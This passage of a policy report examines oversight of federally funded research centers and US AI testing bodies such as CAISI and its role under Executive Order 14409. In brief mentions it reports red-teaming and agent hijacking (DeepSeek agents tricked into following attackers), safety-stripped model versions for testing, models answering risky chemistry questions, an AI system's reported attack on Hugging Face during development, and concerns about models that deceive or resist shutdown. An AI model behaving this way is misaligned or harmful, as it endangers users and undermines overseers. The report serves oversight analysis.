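Centers have taken on more work for outside customers despite needing approval for it. Between fiscal 2001 and 2005, such work grew from $114 million to $270 million at Sandia National Laboratories and from $47 million to $164 million at MITRE's defense center. At Lincoln Laboratory it rose only from $53 million to $64 million. Critics use the term "mission creep" when a center enters new fields or takes on new customers beyond its original purpose. In 1995 an Energy Department task force warned that the laboratories' skills should not become a license to expand into areas that others already covered well.

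The spending figures show that outside work grew, but not whether any of it was unsuitable. The Energy Department's Office of Science, which sponsors ten laboratories, looks closely at any laboratory whose outside work would exceed 20% of its operating budget.

### The staff-year ceiling and the ban on new centers

For fiscal 2021, Congress limited the Defense Department's ten centers to a total of 6,053 staff years and set aside 1,148 of those for the study and analysis centers. A staff year is 1,810 hours of paid technical work. After Congress sets the total, the Pentagon's research office works with the primary sponsors to divide it.

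Every year since 1993, Congress has also barred the Defense Department from establishing new FFRDCs. The newest of the department's ten dates from 1984. The department therefore could not create an FFRDC for AI safety unless Congress changed the law. An existing defense center could take on the work, but the work would have to fit under the ceiling unless the customer was outside the department.

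The ceiling is meant to make officials choose their most important projects, but it also causes them to turn down or delay work that suits the centers. In 2008 Pentagon officials told GAO that the defense budget had grown about 40% since the early 1990s while the ceiling had stayed about the same. GAO's *Defense Science and Technology* (2018) reports that the Software Engineering Institute, an FFRDC at Carnegie Mellon University, declined many requests because of the ceiling. The Pentagon office that manages the centers also said the ceiling significantly constrained their use. The institute and the office would both gain from a higher ceiling, so their complaints are weaker evidence than a count of the rejected projects would be.

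The Defense Business Board found in 2016 that it was unclear how carefully the Defense Department divided the staff years. A Defense Science Board task force wanted to remove the financial caps on the centers and set up an independent outside panel to review how the department used the centers.

The ceiling may accidentally help a center stay independent. If more offices want its help than it can serve, it can offend one of them and still have enough work. But it can't safely offend the officials who divide up the staff years.

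### The five-year reviews

The rules require a sponsor to consider alternatives before it renews an agreement. For its 2022 audit, GAO studied the supporting documents for 11 contracts, all awarded without competition, that covered the Defense Department's ten centers. It found that every primary sponsor had looked for alternatives, though in different ways.

The Navy hired an outside firm to find organizations that could replace the Center for Naval Analyses. The firm listed 1,645 candidates and narrowed them to 21. The Navy decided that all 21 were capable in their own fields but that none had every skill it needed. An incumbent will nearly always pass this test, because it has spent decades building the mix of skills that its sponsor uses. The Navy might have reached a different conclusion if it had asked whether several organizations could share the work.

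The Software Engineering Institute's sponsor asked 91 customers whether they had looked elsewhere, and they reported no feasible alternative. They had already chosen the institute, so they were unlikely to say that someone else could do the job.

Lincoln Laboratory's sponsor used a panel of independent experts to review the laboratory. The panel for an earlier review included a former Air Force official, the former president of another FFRDC, retired senior officers and an industry representative. It judged both the quality of the research and the need for it, and found that no other organization could run a comparable program. The panel's findings are better evidence than a customer survey, although people with such careers are likely to think well of the system.

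In six of the ten unclassified documents that justified the defense contracts, sponsors acknowledged that other organizations could meet some of the requirements. One sponsor argued that no competitor could match the expertise its center had gained over almost 70 years. That may be true, but each renewal without competition strengthens the argument. In 2009 NASA's inspector general found that the agency had not assessed possible competitors to run the Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

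Between the five-year reviews, the primary sponsors assess each center annually, mainly by surveying the offices that pay for its projects. The sponsors of six centers told GAO that they struggled to measure effectiveness, because research may take years to have an effect that can be hard to quantify. The Pentagon's research office, which oversees the program, could see the annual assessments only if sponsors were willing to share them, and some sponsors had resisted its requests for other information, such as spending on individual projects. GAO recommended that the Defense Department require sponsors to report on performance every year, and the department agreed.

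In 2024 GAO found similar weaknesses at the Department of Homeland Security. Officials there had not dealt with the risks of relying on incomplete survey data or thoroughly analyzed customers' written comments. The department's process for coordinating research could also miss some of the centers' projects, so two offices might pay for overlapping work.

### Research that a laboratory chooses for itself

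Some laboratories can spend part of their money on projects that no customer has ordered. The Energy Department set up its program for this in 1992. According to GAO's 2004 audit *Federal Research*, a laboratory could pay for such projects by adding up to 6% to the cost of its work for the department and other agencies. From fiscal 1998 to 2003, the department's contractor-run laboratories spent an average of $296 million a year on them.

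The legal limits depend on the type of laboratory:

| Type of laboratory | Share for self-directed research |
|---|---|
| Energy Department national security laboratories | 5% to 7% of the department's money for their national security work |
| Energy Department laboratories in general, fiscal 2015 | Up to about 6% of the department's money |
| The Defense Department's own laboratories, run by government staff | 2% to 4% of their budgets |
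| Defense Department FFRDCs | Apparently no percentage set by law |

The first range comes from the 2018 edition of the U.S. Code, the second figure from GAO (2016), and the range for the Defense Department's own laboratories from the science policy news service of the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The national security laboratories are the best protected, because the law sets a minimum as well as a maximum. A sponsor that disliked a laboratory's findings couldn't legally cut its self-directed research below 5%.

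Managers at the laboratories that mainly work on nuclear weapons and environmental cleanup told GAO that this money was vital for recruiting and keeping top scientists. Managers at the Office of Science laboratories called it important but less vital, probably because more of their ordinary work is open scientific research.

Defense centers depend more on their sponsors' goodwill. In 2018, officials at the centers told GAO that the Defense Department gave some of them limited funds for their own projects. The Applied Physics Laboratory, for example, noticed that rival countries were developing certain naval technologies and began work on defenses before the Navy would pay for it. The Navy funded the work after the laboratory found a way to reduce the risk.

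An AI safety center could use the same kind of money to test for a danger that its sponsor had not thought of or did not want to investigate. The amount would limit the work, though, so a large study would still need a paying customer.

### Los Alamos and the argument about micromanagement

Los Alamos National Laboratory shows how badly government oversight can fail. In 2000 two of its hard drives went missing. In 2004 staff mishandled classified data and a laser accident partly blinded a student. The laboratory shut down for seven months, which cost $370 million. In 2016 investigators found that it had mishandled hazardous waste, and nine workers were injured during routine maintenance at an electrical substation.

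The Energy Department had the legal power to set rules, inspect the laboratory and replace the contractor, but these powers did not prevent the accidents. GAO put the department's contract management on its list of high-risk programs in the early 1990s, and in 2009 narrowed the listing to major contracts and projects in two parts of the department. One of them, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees Los Alamos and two other laboratories, was still on the list in 2025. Jacobson (2014) reports in *Governance Panel to Congress* that the leaders of a panel appointed by Congress testified in March 2014 that the way the government ran this agency was not working.

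Others thought the department already interfered too much. In 2013 three think tanks, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the liberal Center for American Progress and the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that officials were approving and rechecking decisions that researchers and laboratory managers should make. They pointed to the hundreds of department employees based at the laboratories and said this oversight delayed routine business and made it more expensive.

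The think tanks still wanted the department to punish a laboratory that failed, if necessary by firing its contractor, but they objected to imposing new rules on every laboratory after a mistake at one. Howieson's panelists likewise said that regulation had grown through requirements that each responded to a particular incident, and that their combined burden made laboratory staff feel distrusted.

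The accidents at Los Alamos are consistent with the think tanks' complaint, because officials can spend so much time on routine approvals that they overlook serious hazards. Since 2002 the department has tried to check fewer individual decisions and rely more on information from each laboratory's own system for finding problems. The National Academy of Public Administration, which advises the government on management, warned in 2013 that some of these systems were better developed than others, and said the department had to verify that they could catch problems early.

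Outside reviews may have added to the burden without solving the problem. Howieson and Taylor (2016), in *The Impact of External Reviews of the Department of Energy Laboratories*, count more than fifty reports on these laboratories over two decades. They suggest that reviewers would not have needed to write two or three a year if earlier reports had worked.

A center that stores unreleased AI models or classified test results will need strict security. The experience at Los Alamos supports letting officials inspect that security closely, but not letting them control the research or its conclusions.

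### Does a new contractor do better?

A sponsor unhappy with a center can invite other organizations to compete to run it. From fiscal 1998 to 2009, Congress required the Energy Department to do this for all its laboratory contracts unless the energy secretary granted a waiver and explained why. A commission that advised the department in 2003 supported competition because it "imposes discipline" and could produce better performance than oversight alone.

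The department estimated in 2009 that competing a contract took about 18 months of staff time and cost each bidder $3 million to $5 million. It also concluded that new contractors had in most cases performed no better overall than the old ones. Some contracts had improved, but the department thought it could arguably have achieved the same gains without competition.

The department had a reason to reach this conclusion, since it wanted to decide for itself when to hold a competition. Its comparison of old and new contractors would also miss any improvement by a contractor that worked harder for fear of losing its contract and then kept it. Still, the finding makes sense, because a new contractor replaces a laboratory's top managers but inherits its sponsor, its mission and often its old buildings.

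In 2003 the energy secretary announced that the Department of Energy would open the contract to run Los Alamos to bids, and by 2008 Los Alamos National Security was running the laboratory. More safety problems followed, and in 2018 the department gave the contract to Triad National Security, a partnership of the research nonprofit Battelle, the Texas A&M University System and the University of California. Reporters doubted that much would change, because the University of California had also belonged to the previous team.

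The Defense Department has kept the contractors that run its research centers. In 1997 the Defense Science Board criticized the lack of competition for these contracts, but no general change followed. In 2008 the Defense Department was the only one of the four departments GAO studied that consistently awarded them without competition, and it was still doing so in 2022.

Competition can also threaten technical independence. A sponsor that disliked a center's advice could put the center's contract out to bid and give cost or poor performance as the reason. An AI center's agreement could reduce this risk by requiring the sponsor to publish its evidence for that reason before seeking bids.

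### Unwelcome findings

Auditors can measure costs, check whether officials followed the rules, and count satisfied customers. They have a much harder time finding out whether a center left something out of a report because the sponsor would not like it.

Customer surveys can reward caution. Officials rate a center on several measures, including its responsiveness, the working relationship, and how well it met their technical needs. An official may give low marks to a center whose study found problems with the official's program. One defense sponsor told GAO that a score of three out of five or lower led to a discussion of whether the center needed to correct something. High scores could mean that a center gives excellent advice or that it avoids upsetting officials.

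Funding adds to the pressure on centers. In 1995, less than a tenth of the defense centers' money came from budget lines of their own, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. Most came from the programs they worked on, so a center might have to criticize the program paying for its study. The office still thought centers were better placed to judge equipment than government employees, who might have to criticize something their own boss had ordered.

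Conflicts of interest are easier to audit than candor, but written policies don't always prevent them. In 2006 the Institute for Defense Analyses studied whether the Air Force should buy F-22 fighters under a multiyear contract. Its president was also a director of a company that made a missile launcher for the plane and could profit from the purchase. Members of Congress and the public raised concerns, and he resigned that September. The Pentagon's inspector general later found that his seats on the boards of two defense subcontractors had violated the institute's policy. The department then required staff who could influence findings to report their financial interests every year. In 2019 GAO found that all five study and analysis centers had policies that met the government's requirements, though the institute had also had a policy in 2006.

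GAO's 2019 audit also describes how one of the five centers criticized its sponsor, the Defense Department. The center studied why weapons cost more than planned and concluded that the department needed to reexamine its assumptions about cost, schedule and performance. Department officials told GAO that the study contributed to changes in policy, procedures and training.

The cost study shows that a center can tell the Pentagon that the department's own planning is part of the problem, and that officials sometimes act on the advice. It was a fairly easy case, however, because weapons programs were already well known to run over budget and the department had to approve the study before it began. The 1952 Summer Study was a harder test, because its scientists recommended a warning line that the Air Force opposed. The account of what happened after the cost study also comes from the officials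 who received it, and one success does not show how many other findings officials ignored.

To measure candor, reviewers would have to compare drafts with final reports, ask staff in private what they had removed, and check what sponsors did with the warnings. GAO's audits of 2008 and 2022 did none of this. The Defense Business Board recommended in 2016 that independent experts examine the quality of each defense center's work every seven to ten years. Experts with access to the drafts could also look for signs of pressure, but AI changes so fast that these reviews would need to be much more frequent.

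## Government AI testing bodies, 2023–2026

A federally funded research center is run by a contractor under a written agreement with the agency that funds it. CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, has neither. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency responsible for measurement methods and technical standards. CAISSI has had three names since 2023, and it lost two directors between April and July 2026.

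### Three names in three years

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 established the US AI Safety Institute. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, but kept the institute. That June, NIST (2025) announced that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would be the AI industry's main government contact for testing and joint research.

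The center continued testing models after the word "safety" was dropped from its name. The new name had suggested a change of purpose, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that observers expected the center to turn from making AI safe to speeding it up.

Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). By mid-October 2026, CAISI had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

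Presidents and a commerce secretary made these changes without needing a vote in Congress. Another administration could change the center's mission again just as quickly, which makes it hard to promise a researcher ten years of work on one problem.

### What the developers agreed to

The institute signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company agreed to give NIST access to its major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and left out other leading developers.

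On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. The center now had access to models from five major developers, but not from Meta.

Developers often give the center versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. An ordinary version might refuse to help attack a computer network, leaving testers unsure whether it could. Without safeguards, testers can measure what the model can do, which is roughly what a criminal would get by breaking through the safeguards.

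The agreements allow tests in classified facilities. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models not yet released. Developers had therefore cooperated for almost two years, though no law required it. The count is weaker evidence that the tests made anyone safer, because NIST did not say how many found a serious problem or led a company to change its plans.

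Industry welcomed the new agreements. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, called CAISI "the right institutional home" for this work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. OpenAI later asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. The companies know the center's work well, so their praise is some evidence of its value. But they take part voluntarily, so the center has a reason not to upset them, much as a defense center does with the office paying for its study.

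### What an assessment involves

For a report on DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model, CAISI ran the model and several American ones on nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

Two of the nine benchmarks, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, used questions that the developers were unlikely to have seen. ARC-AGI-2 is a partly private set of abstract reasoning problems, and PortBench is a software engineering test that CAISI built. Hidden questions give a more reliable result because a model trained on the questions can score well without being able to solve new problems.

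CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was the most capable Chinese model yet in these fields and was about eight months behind the leading American ones. It also compared the cost of using DeepSeek V4 on seven benchmarks with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model in the comparison. DeepSeek V4 was more cost-efficient on five of the seven, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive across the full set.

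An earlier CAISI evaluation, of DeepSeek V3.1, was more favorable to American companies. CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance. It also found that DeepSeek's models were far easier to hijack when they worked as agents, meaning that an attacker could trick them into following the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. That CAISI reported a less favorable cost comparison the second time is a small sign of candor.

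DeepSeek was a fairly comfortable subject for CAISI. Anyone can download its models, so the center needed no permission to test them, and the administration was happy to hear that China was behind. Publishing evidence that a leading American model was unsafe, when its developer objected and could stop cooperating, would be a much harder test of the center's independence.

DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI made with the center, addresses danger more directly. Experts selected its 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and synthesizing chemicals, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. The questions could come from either an honest chemist or somebody making a weapon, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly contained openly harmful requests. The researchers wanted to know how much a model would help a novice and whether it would recognize the risk.

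Scale tested about 30 frontier models. On average they answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best got about 67% right, according to FedScoop. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous. The researchers had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale had the expertise to build the test. This resembles the division between "the what" and "the how" that the laboratory panels recommended. Their joint research agreement, dating from February 2025, lets a small center use skills its own staff may lack. But Scale also builds testing tools for private companies, and its policy chief offered to make similar benchmarks in any other field the government cares about. Its interest in further work makes it less independent than an FFRDC,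 which is barred from competing for such work.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, four weeks after CAISI announced its new agreements. The order gave other agencies the leading role in testing models for hacking ability. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to set up the process. The NSA is a military intelligence agency with long experience of computer security, and CISA helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure.

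Their first task was to create classified benchmarks for advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting CISA's director, the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House.

The second task was to design a voluntary framework for developers. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes three things a participating company could do:

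1. It could ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
2. If so, it could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners," under rules that protect its trade secrets.
3. It could work with the government to choose those partners, which would get the model early to help secure critical infrastructure.

The order does not mention CAISI, and Commerce is only to be consulted, through NIST's director. The order also states that nothing in this part authorizes a mandatory license or approval before a company releases a model.

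The NSA is well suited to test whether a model can hack, since its staff know how attacks work and can use secret intelligence about them. But a hacking benchmark does not measure whether a model could help make a chemical weapon or would deceive its users. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, toward security against threats such as cyberattacks. CAISI can continue to work on other dangers, as DualChem shows, but without the order's backing.

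The research service also lists ways the voluntary framework could miss a dangerous model. A major developer could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or 30 days could be too short to find the problem. The order provides no new money, and storing sensitive details about many companies' models in government systems would create an attractive target for spies and criminals.

"Voluntary" may also be slightly misleading, because a developer that knows the government might act against it has more reason to accept an invitation. The administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and the research service suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' compliance.

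The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. It also objects that there are no public criteria for who counts as a trusted partner. The first objection would apply even if everyone at the NSA were honest and capable. Lincoln Laboratory had a similar problem in the 1950s, when it judged the trials of its own air defense system.

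### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Interest in it was high because AI agents had broken into real companies' systems a few weeks earlier. But *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

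Some secrecy is reasonable because developers could train their models to pass a published test, and detailed hacking tasks might teach people how to hack. But these reasons don't apply to everything in the framework. CAISI used hidden questions to test DeepSeek V4 and still published its method and scores. The White House could similarly publish the rules for taking part and the number of models tested without revealing any questions.

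On September 29, Trump met the heads of leading AI companies, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." It calls for internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). By early November the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies kept their promises.

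CAISI would be an obvious candidate for that checking. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) notes that the center has a role in the framework for testing models before release, but the government has not explained how the center's work fits with the NSA's.

### Money and the British institute

CAISI's $10 million a year is small even for the Commerce Department. The cybersecurity center that MITRE runs for NIST spends almost three times as much on research. A larger budget would let CAISI hire more people, buy more computing and depend less on partners such as Scale, but it would not remove the civil-service pay cap.

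Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has a budget of around $80 million a year. This is about eight times the budget of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), though far fewer of the leading AI developers are British.

The comparison weakens one argument for an FFRDC, because a government can give AI testing a serious budget by funding its own office. The stronger arguments concern pay and protection from political pressure. The British institute and CAISI are both vulnerable to such pressure because they belong to departments led by politicians.

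### Directors, reports and the White House

In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, to direct CAISI. He left after four days, and Axios wrote that officials had reportedly pushed him out. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The department gave no reason, according to Quartz (2026). Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director in June, took over as acting director of CAISI and still held both jobs in November.

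The public does not know why either man left, so their departures do not prove political interference, but they do show that the post has little protection. An FFRDC's trustees choose its director, so an official who wanted to replace one within a week would have to persuade them first.

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the executive order, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

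At least one objection to the secrecy came from the president's own party. On June 30 Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked two White House officials to let CAISI resume publishing as far as possible. His letter (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026) praised the NSA's expertise and proposed that it work with CAISI. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and said CAISI had published its research on DeepSeek so that businesses could avoid unsafe Chinese models.

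The pause was not complete, at least at first. CAISI (2026) produced a 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The assessment includes a market value from July 17, so it was finished on or after that date. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) at the time of its release, with abilities similar to those of an OpenAI model from December 2025. Officials may have made an exception for Chinese models, or relaxed the pause and later reimposed it. By November, according to ABC News, the center had stopped publishing its research.

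If the government published only its reports on Chinese models, readers would learn where those models fall short but nothing about the American models that most of them use. That would harm public knowledge more than the number of unpublished reports suggests. The government's car safety agency, by contrast, publishes its crash tests, so buyers can compare cars from any country.

In October The Information reported a plan to transfer three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Budd had written to these two officials. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center, according to a senior Commerce official.

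Explaining the move, a White House official told The Information that coordination with the Commerce Department had been difficult and that the center's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI. The Associated Press account in November described only an informal request to report to the White House. The two accounts, which rely on different sources, differ on how formal the change was but agree on its direction.

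Critics fear that officials will soften findings to please the AI industry, but nobody has produced an example of an altered report. If the center publishes nothing, outsiders will have no earlier version to compare with whatever the White House eventually announces, so an alteration would be very hard to detect.

Supporters of the move expect it to bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money, and there is some precedent for this. The OSRD reported directly to President Roosevelt, and that access helped Vannevar Bush's scientists resist admirals and generals. A testing center with the president's support could similarly insist on information that a department or company would prefer to withhold. Trump has also been paying more attention to AI. On October 4 he announced a Super Intelligence Force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026),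 and that month he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy. The White House says he has also asked his science advisory council for a report on AI's risks.

But Bush ran an agency with its own funding, and Roosevelt did not interfere in its research. The military also wanted to hear when a radar set failed, because its own crews would have to use it. A White House that wants American AI companies to stay ahead may be less eager to hear that one of their models failed a safety test. CAISI has an acting director with another full-time job and a budget too small to give it much bargaining power, so moving it closer to the president would probably increase his control over the center more than its influence over him.

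## Who holds the technology: radar in 1940 and frontier AI in 2026

CAISSI's officials see only what AI developers agree to show them, regardless of whom the officials report to. The Radiation Laboratory did not have this problem with radar, because the British government gave its allies the key invention and the US military bought nearly everything the laboratory designed. Today's frontier models belong to companies that own the computing power and have a large private market. If the wartime laboratories succeeded mainly because the government controlled the technology, a similar contract for AI safety might achieve much less.

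### How the United States got the magnetron

In early 1940 radar designers wanted to use microwaves but had no powerful source of them. John Randall and Henry Boot, physicists at Birmingham University, solved the problem with the cavity magnetron, which produced kilowatts of power. IEEE AESS's *The History Column* (2019) notes that inventors in France, Russia and Japan had made cavity magnetrons earlier, but nobody had pursued them.

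The British hesitated before revealing the magnetron's design (Brittain, *The Magnetron and the Beginnings of the Microwave Age*, 1985). In autumn 1940, Sir Henry Tizard's mission took a magnetron to North America. The United States was still neutral, and Britain hoped to trade its inventions for help with the war (Evanson, *The Tizard Mission*). The British showed the device to the NDRC on September 28, according to Britain's Imperial War Museums. The Microwave Committee sponsored rapid production, and Bell made the first 30 magnetrons in October. American factories had made well over a million by the end of the war, according to Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections*.

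Britain gave the Americans its radar device in 1940 and let them copy it. Within weeks they had their own supply, which Britain could not have taken away if it had changed its mind. An agency that tests a company's AI model can use it temporarily, on terms the company has accepted, but gets no right to build its own copy.

| | Microwave radar, 1940–1945 | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
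| **Who owns the key technology?** | Britain shared the magnetron, and the US government had first claim on the Radiation Laboratory's inventions. | Companies own the leading models and control the computers that run them. |
| **Who grants access?** | The British government did at first, and then the NDRC and the armed services. | The developer does, unless it has published the model or a law requires access. |
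| **Who buys?** | The armed forces bought nearly all of it. | Businesses and private users buy most of it, and the government is one customer among many. |
| **Who can stop the work?** | The NDRC could let a contract run out. | The developer can. The US government has no general licensing power, though it did make Anthropic suspend access to one model. |

CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* similarly says that the Defense Department had a large part in developing nuclear weapons and the internet, whereas private firms have driven frontier AI and commercial incentives have shaped it.

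The table slightly oversimplifies 1940. Companies already knew a lot about radio, and several refused the NDRC's first patent clause and got better terms. AI developers have far more of this kind of bargaining power because they could stay in business without the government.

### Knowledge that only the government has

The government still has some knowledge that AI companies need and can't get elsewhere. A company can't easily tell whether its chatbot gives dangerous answers about nuclear weapons, because the people who know which answers are dangerous work with classified information. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a tool it had built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and the national laboratories to deal with this problem (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025). The tool is a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories,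 as a spam filter sorts email.

NNSA staff spent a year in a secure environment trying to get dangerous information out of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. They then wrote a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept it at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic. The company turned the list into a classifier.

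The NNSA could not share weapons secrets, and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked the classifier's answers, Anthropic adjusted it, and they repeated the process.

In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These percentages imply that roughly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful. Almost all real conversations are harmless, so the false alarm rate matters a great deal, but the test measured it poorly. If there were about 80 harmless prompts, a classifier that wrongly flags one in 50 would have a one-in-five chance of flagging none of them.

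When Anthropic ran the classifier on a portion of real traffic, it wrongly flagged people who were discussing news from the Middle East. Anthropic corrected the error with a second tool that summarizes several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from Anthropic alone, because the NNSA had checked only the invented prompts.

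The project shows that a government laboratory can give a company something valuable in return for cooperation. A new center might similarly offer developers secret intelligence about chemical weapons or cyberattacks. But the government has no such intelligence on whether a model will deceive its users or resist being shut down. Developers probably know more about those dangers than officials do, so a center would have less to offer them.

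### Judging what other people have built

MITRE and the Aerospace Corporation are closer precedents for AI evaluation than the Radiation Laboratory, because their engineers evaluated systems built by others. But suppliers shared their data partly to win government contracts. An AI developer that refused to share might lose its federal business but would keep its other customers.

The government has some influence as a customer. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is meant to speed up science with AI, and the department's 17 national laboratories, 16 of which are FFRDCs, are to use company models for it. On December 18, 2025, the department and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes it as a framework for sharing information and planning later agreements. Anthropic announced a multi-year partnership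 in which it seeks to provide the department's researchers with Claude and with engineers who would build tools for them.

Some laboratories were already using these models. OpenAI had installed its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers at the three nuclear weapons laboratories. In one joint event, more than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories tried frontier models on problems from their own fields and reported how well the models did. OpenAI and Los Alamos also developed evaluations of how scientists can safely use AI in laboratory work.

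People who use a model every day learn where it fails, as radar crews did with their sets. They don't learn how the developer trained the model or what the model did inside the company before release, and neither company's announcement gives the laboratories a right to find out. A laboratory that relies on a developer's models and hopes for more joint projects has a reason to stay on good terms with it. The Energy Department could use its position as a customer to ask for inspection rights in the later agreements, and have a different laboratory carry out the inspections.

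CSIS also warns that unreleased models are valuable targets for foreign spies, and that the weapons laboratories' research networks are less isolated than their classified weapons systems. An intruder who only wanted to steal a company's model could appear to be spying on nuclear systems, which might provoke a much stronger response than the theft deserved. This is a reason to keep a center that stores unreleased models away from nuclear weapons work, even though the laboratories have useful secrets.

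### Models that anyone can download

Researchers can study an open-weight model without the developer's permission. They can run it on their own computers, remove its safeguards, retrain it and examine its internal workings. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen in 2025 without their developers' involvement. It tested closed models, listed in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, in partnership with the developers.

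The value of this freedom depends partly on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on a common index and finds the date when a publicly available closed model first matched it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

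Other measures give somewhat longer delays. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity, the subject of Executive Order 14409. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so open models are probably further behind the best systems in existence.

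Being a few months behind hardly matters for much of the research a center would do. A team developing a way to detect deception can start with Kimi and later ask companies to let it try the method on newer models. But in an emergency, officials may need advice about a model that nobody outside one company has used, and experience with an older model may not help much.

Open-weight releases also leave out most information about how a model was trained. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable releases and found that none included the description of training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. Researchers can therefore see that a model behaves badly but can't trace the behavior to its training. Developers can also stop releasing these models, and Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 before deciding against it.

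### Outside evaluators in company offices

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models work against their developers' intentions, thinks testing a finished model comes too late. A model might cause harm while its developer is still using it internally, and the danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The problem arose during development, long before the final version that outsiders usually test.

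Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already given METR, an outside organization, access to their most capable internal models, including unreleased systems, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Meta took part even though it had no testing agreement with CAISI. METR reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

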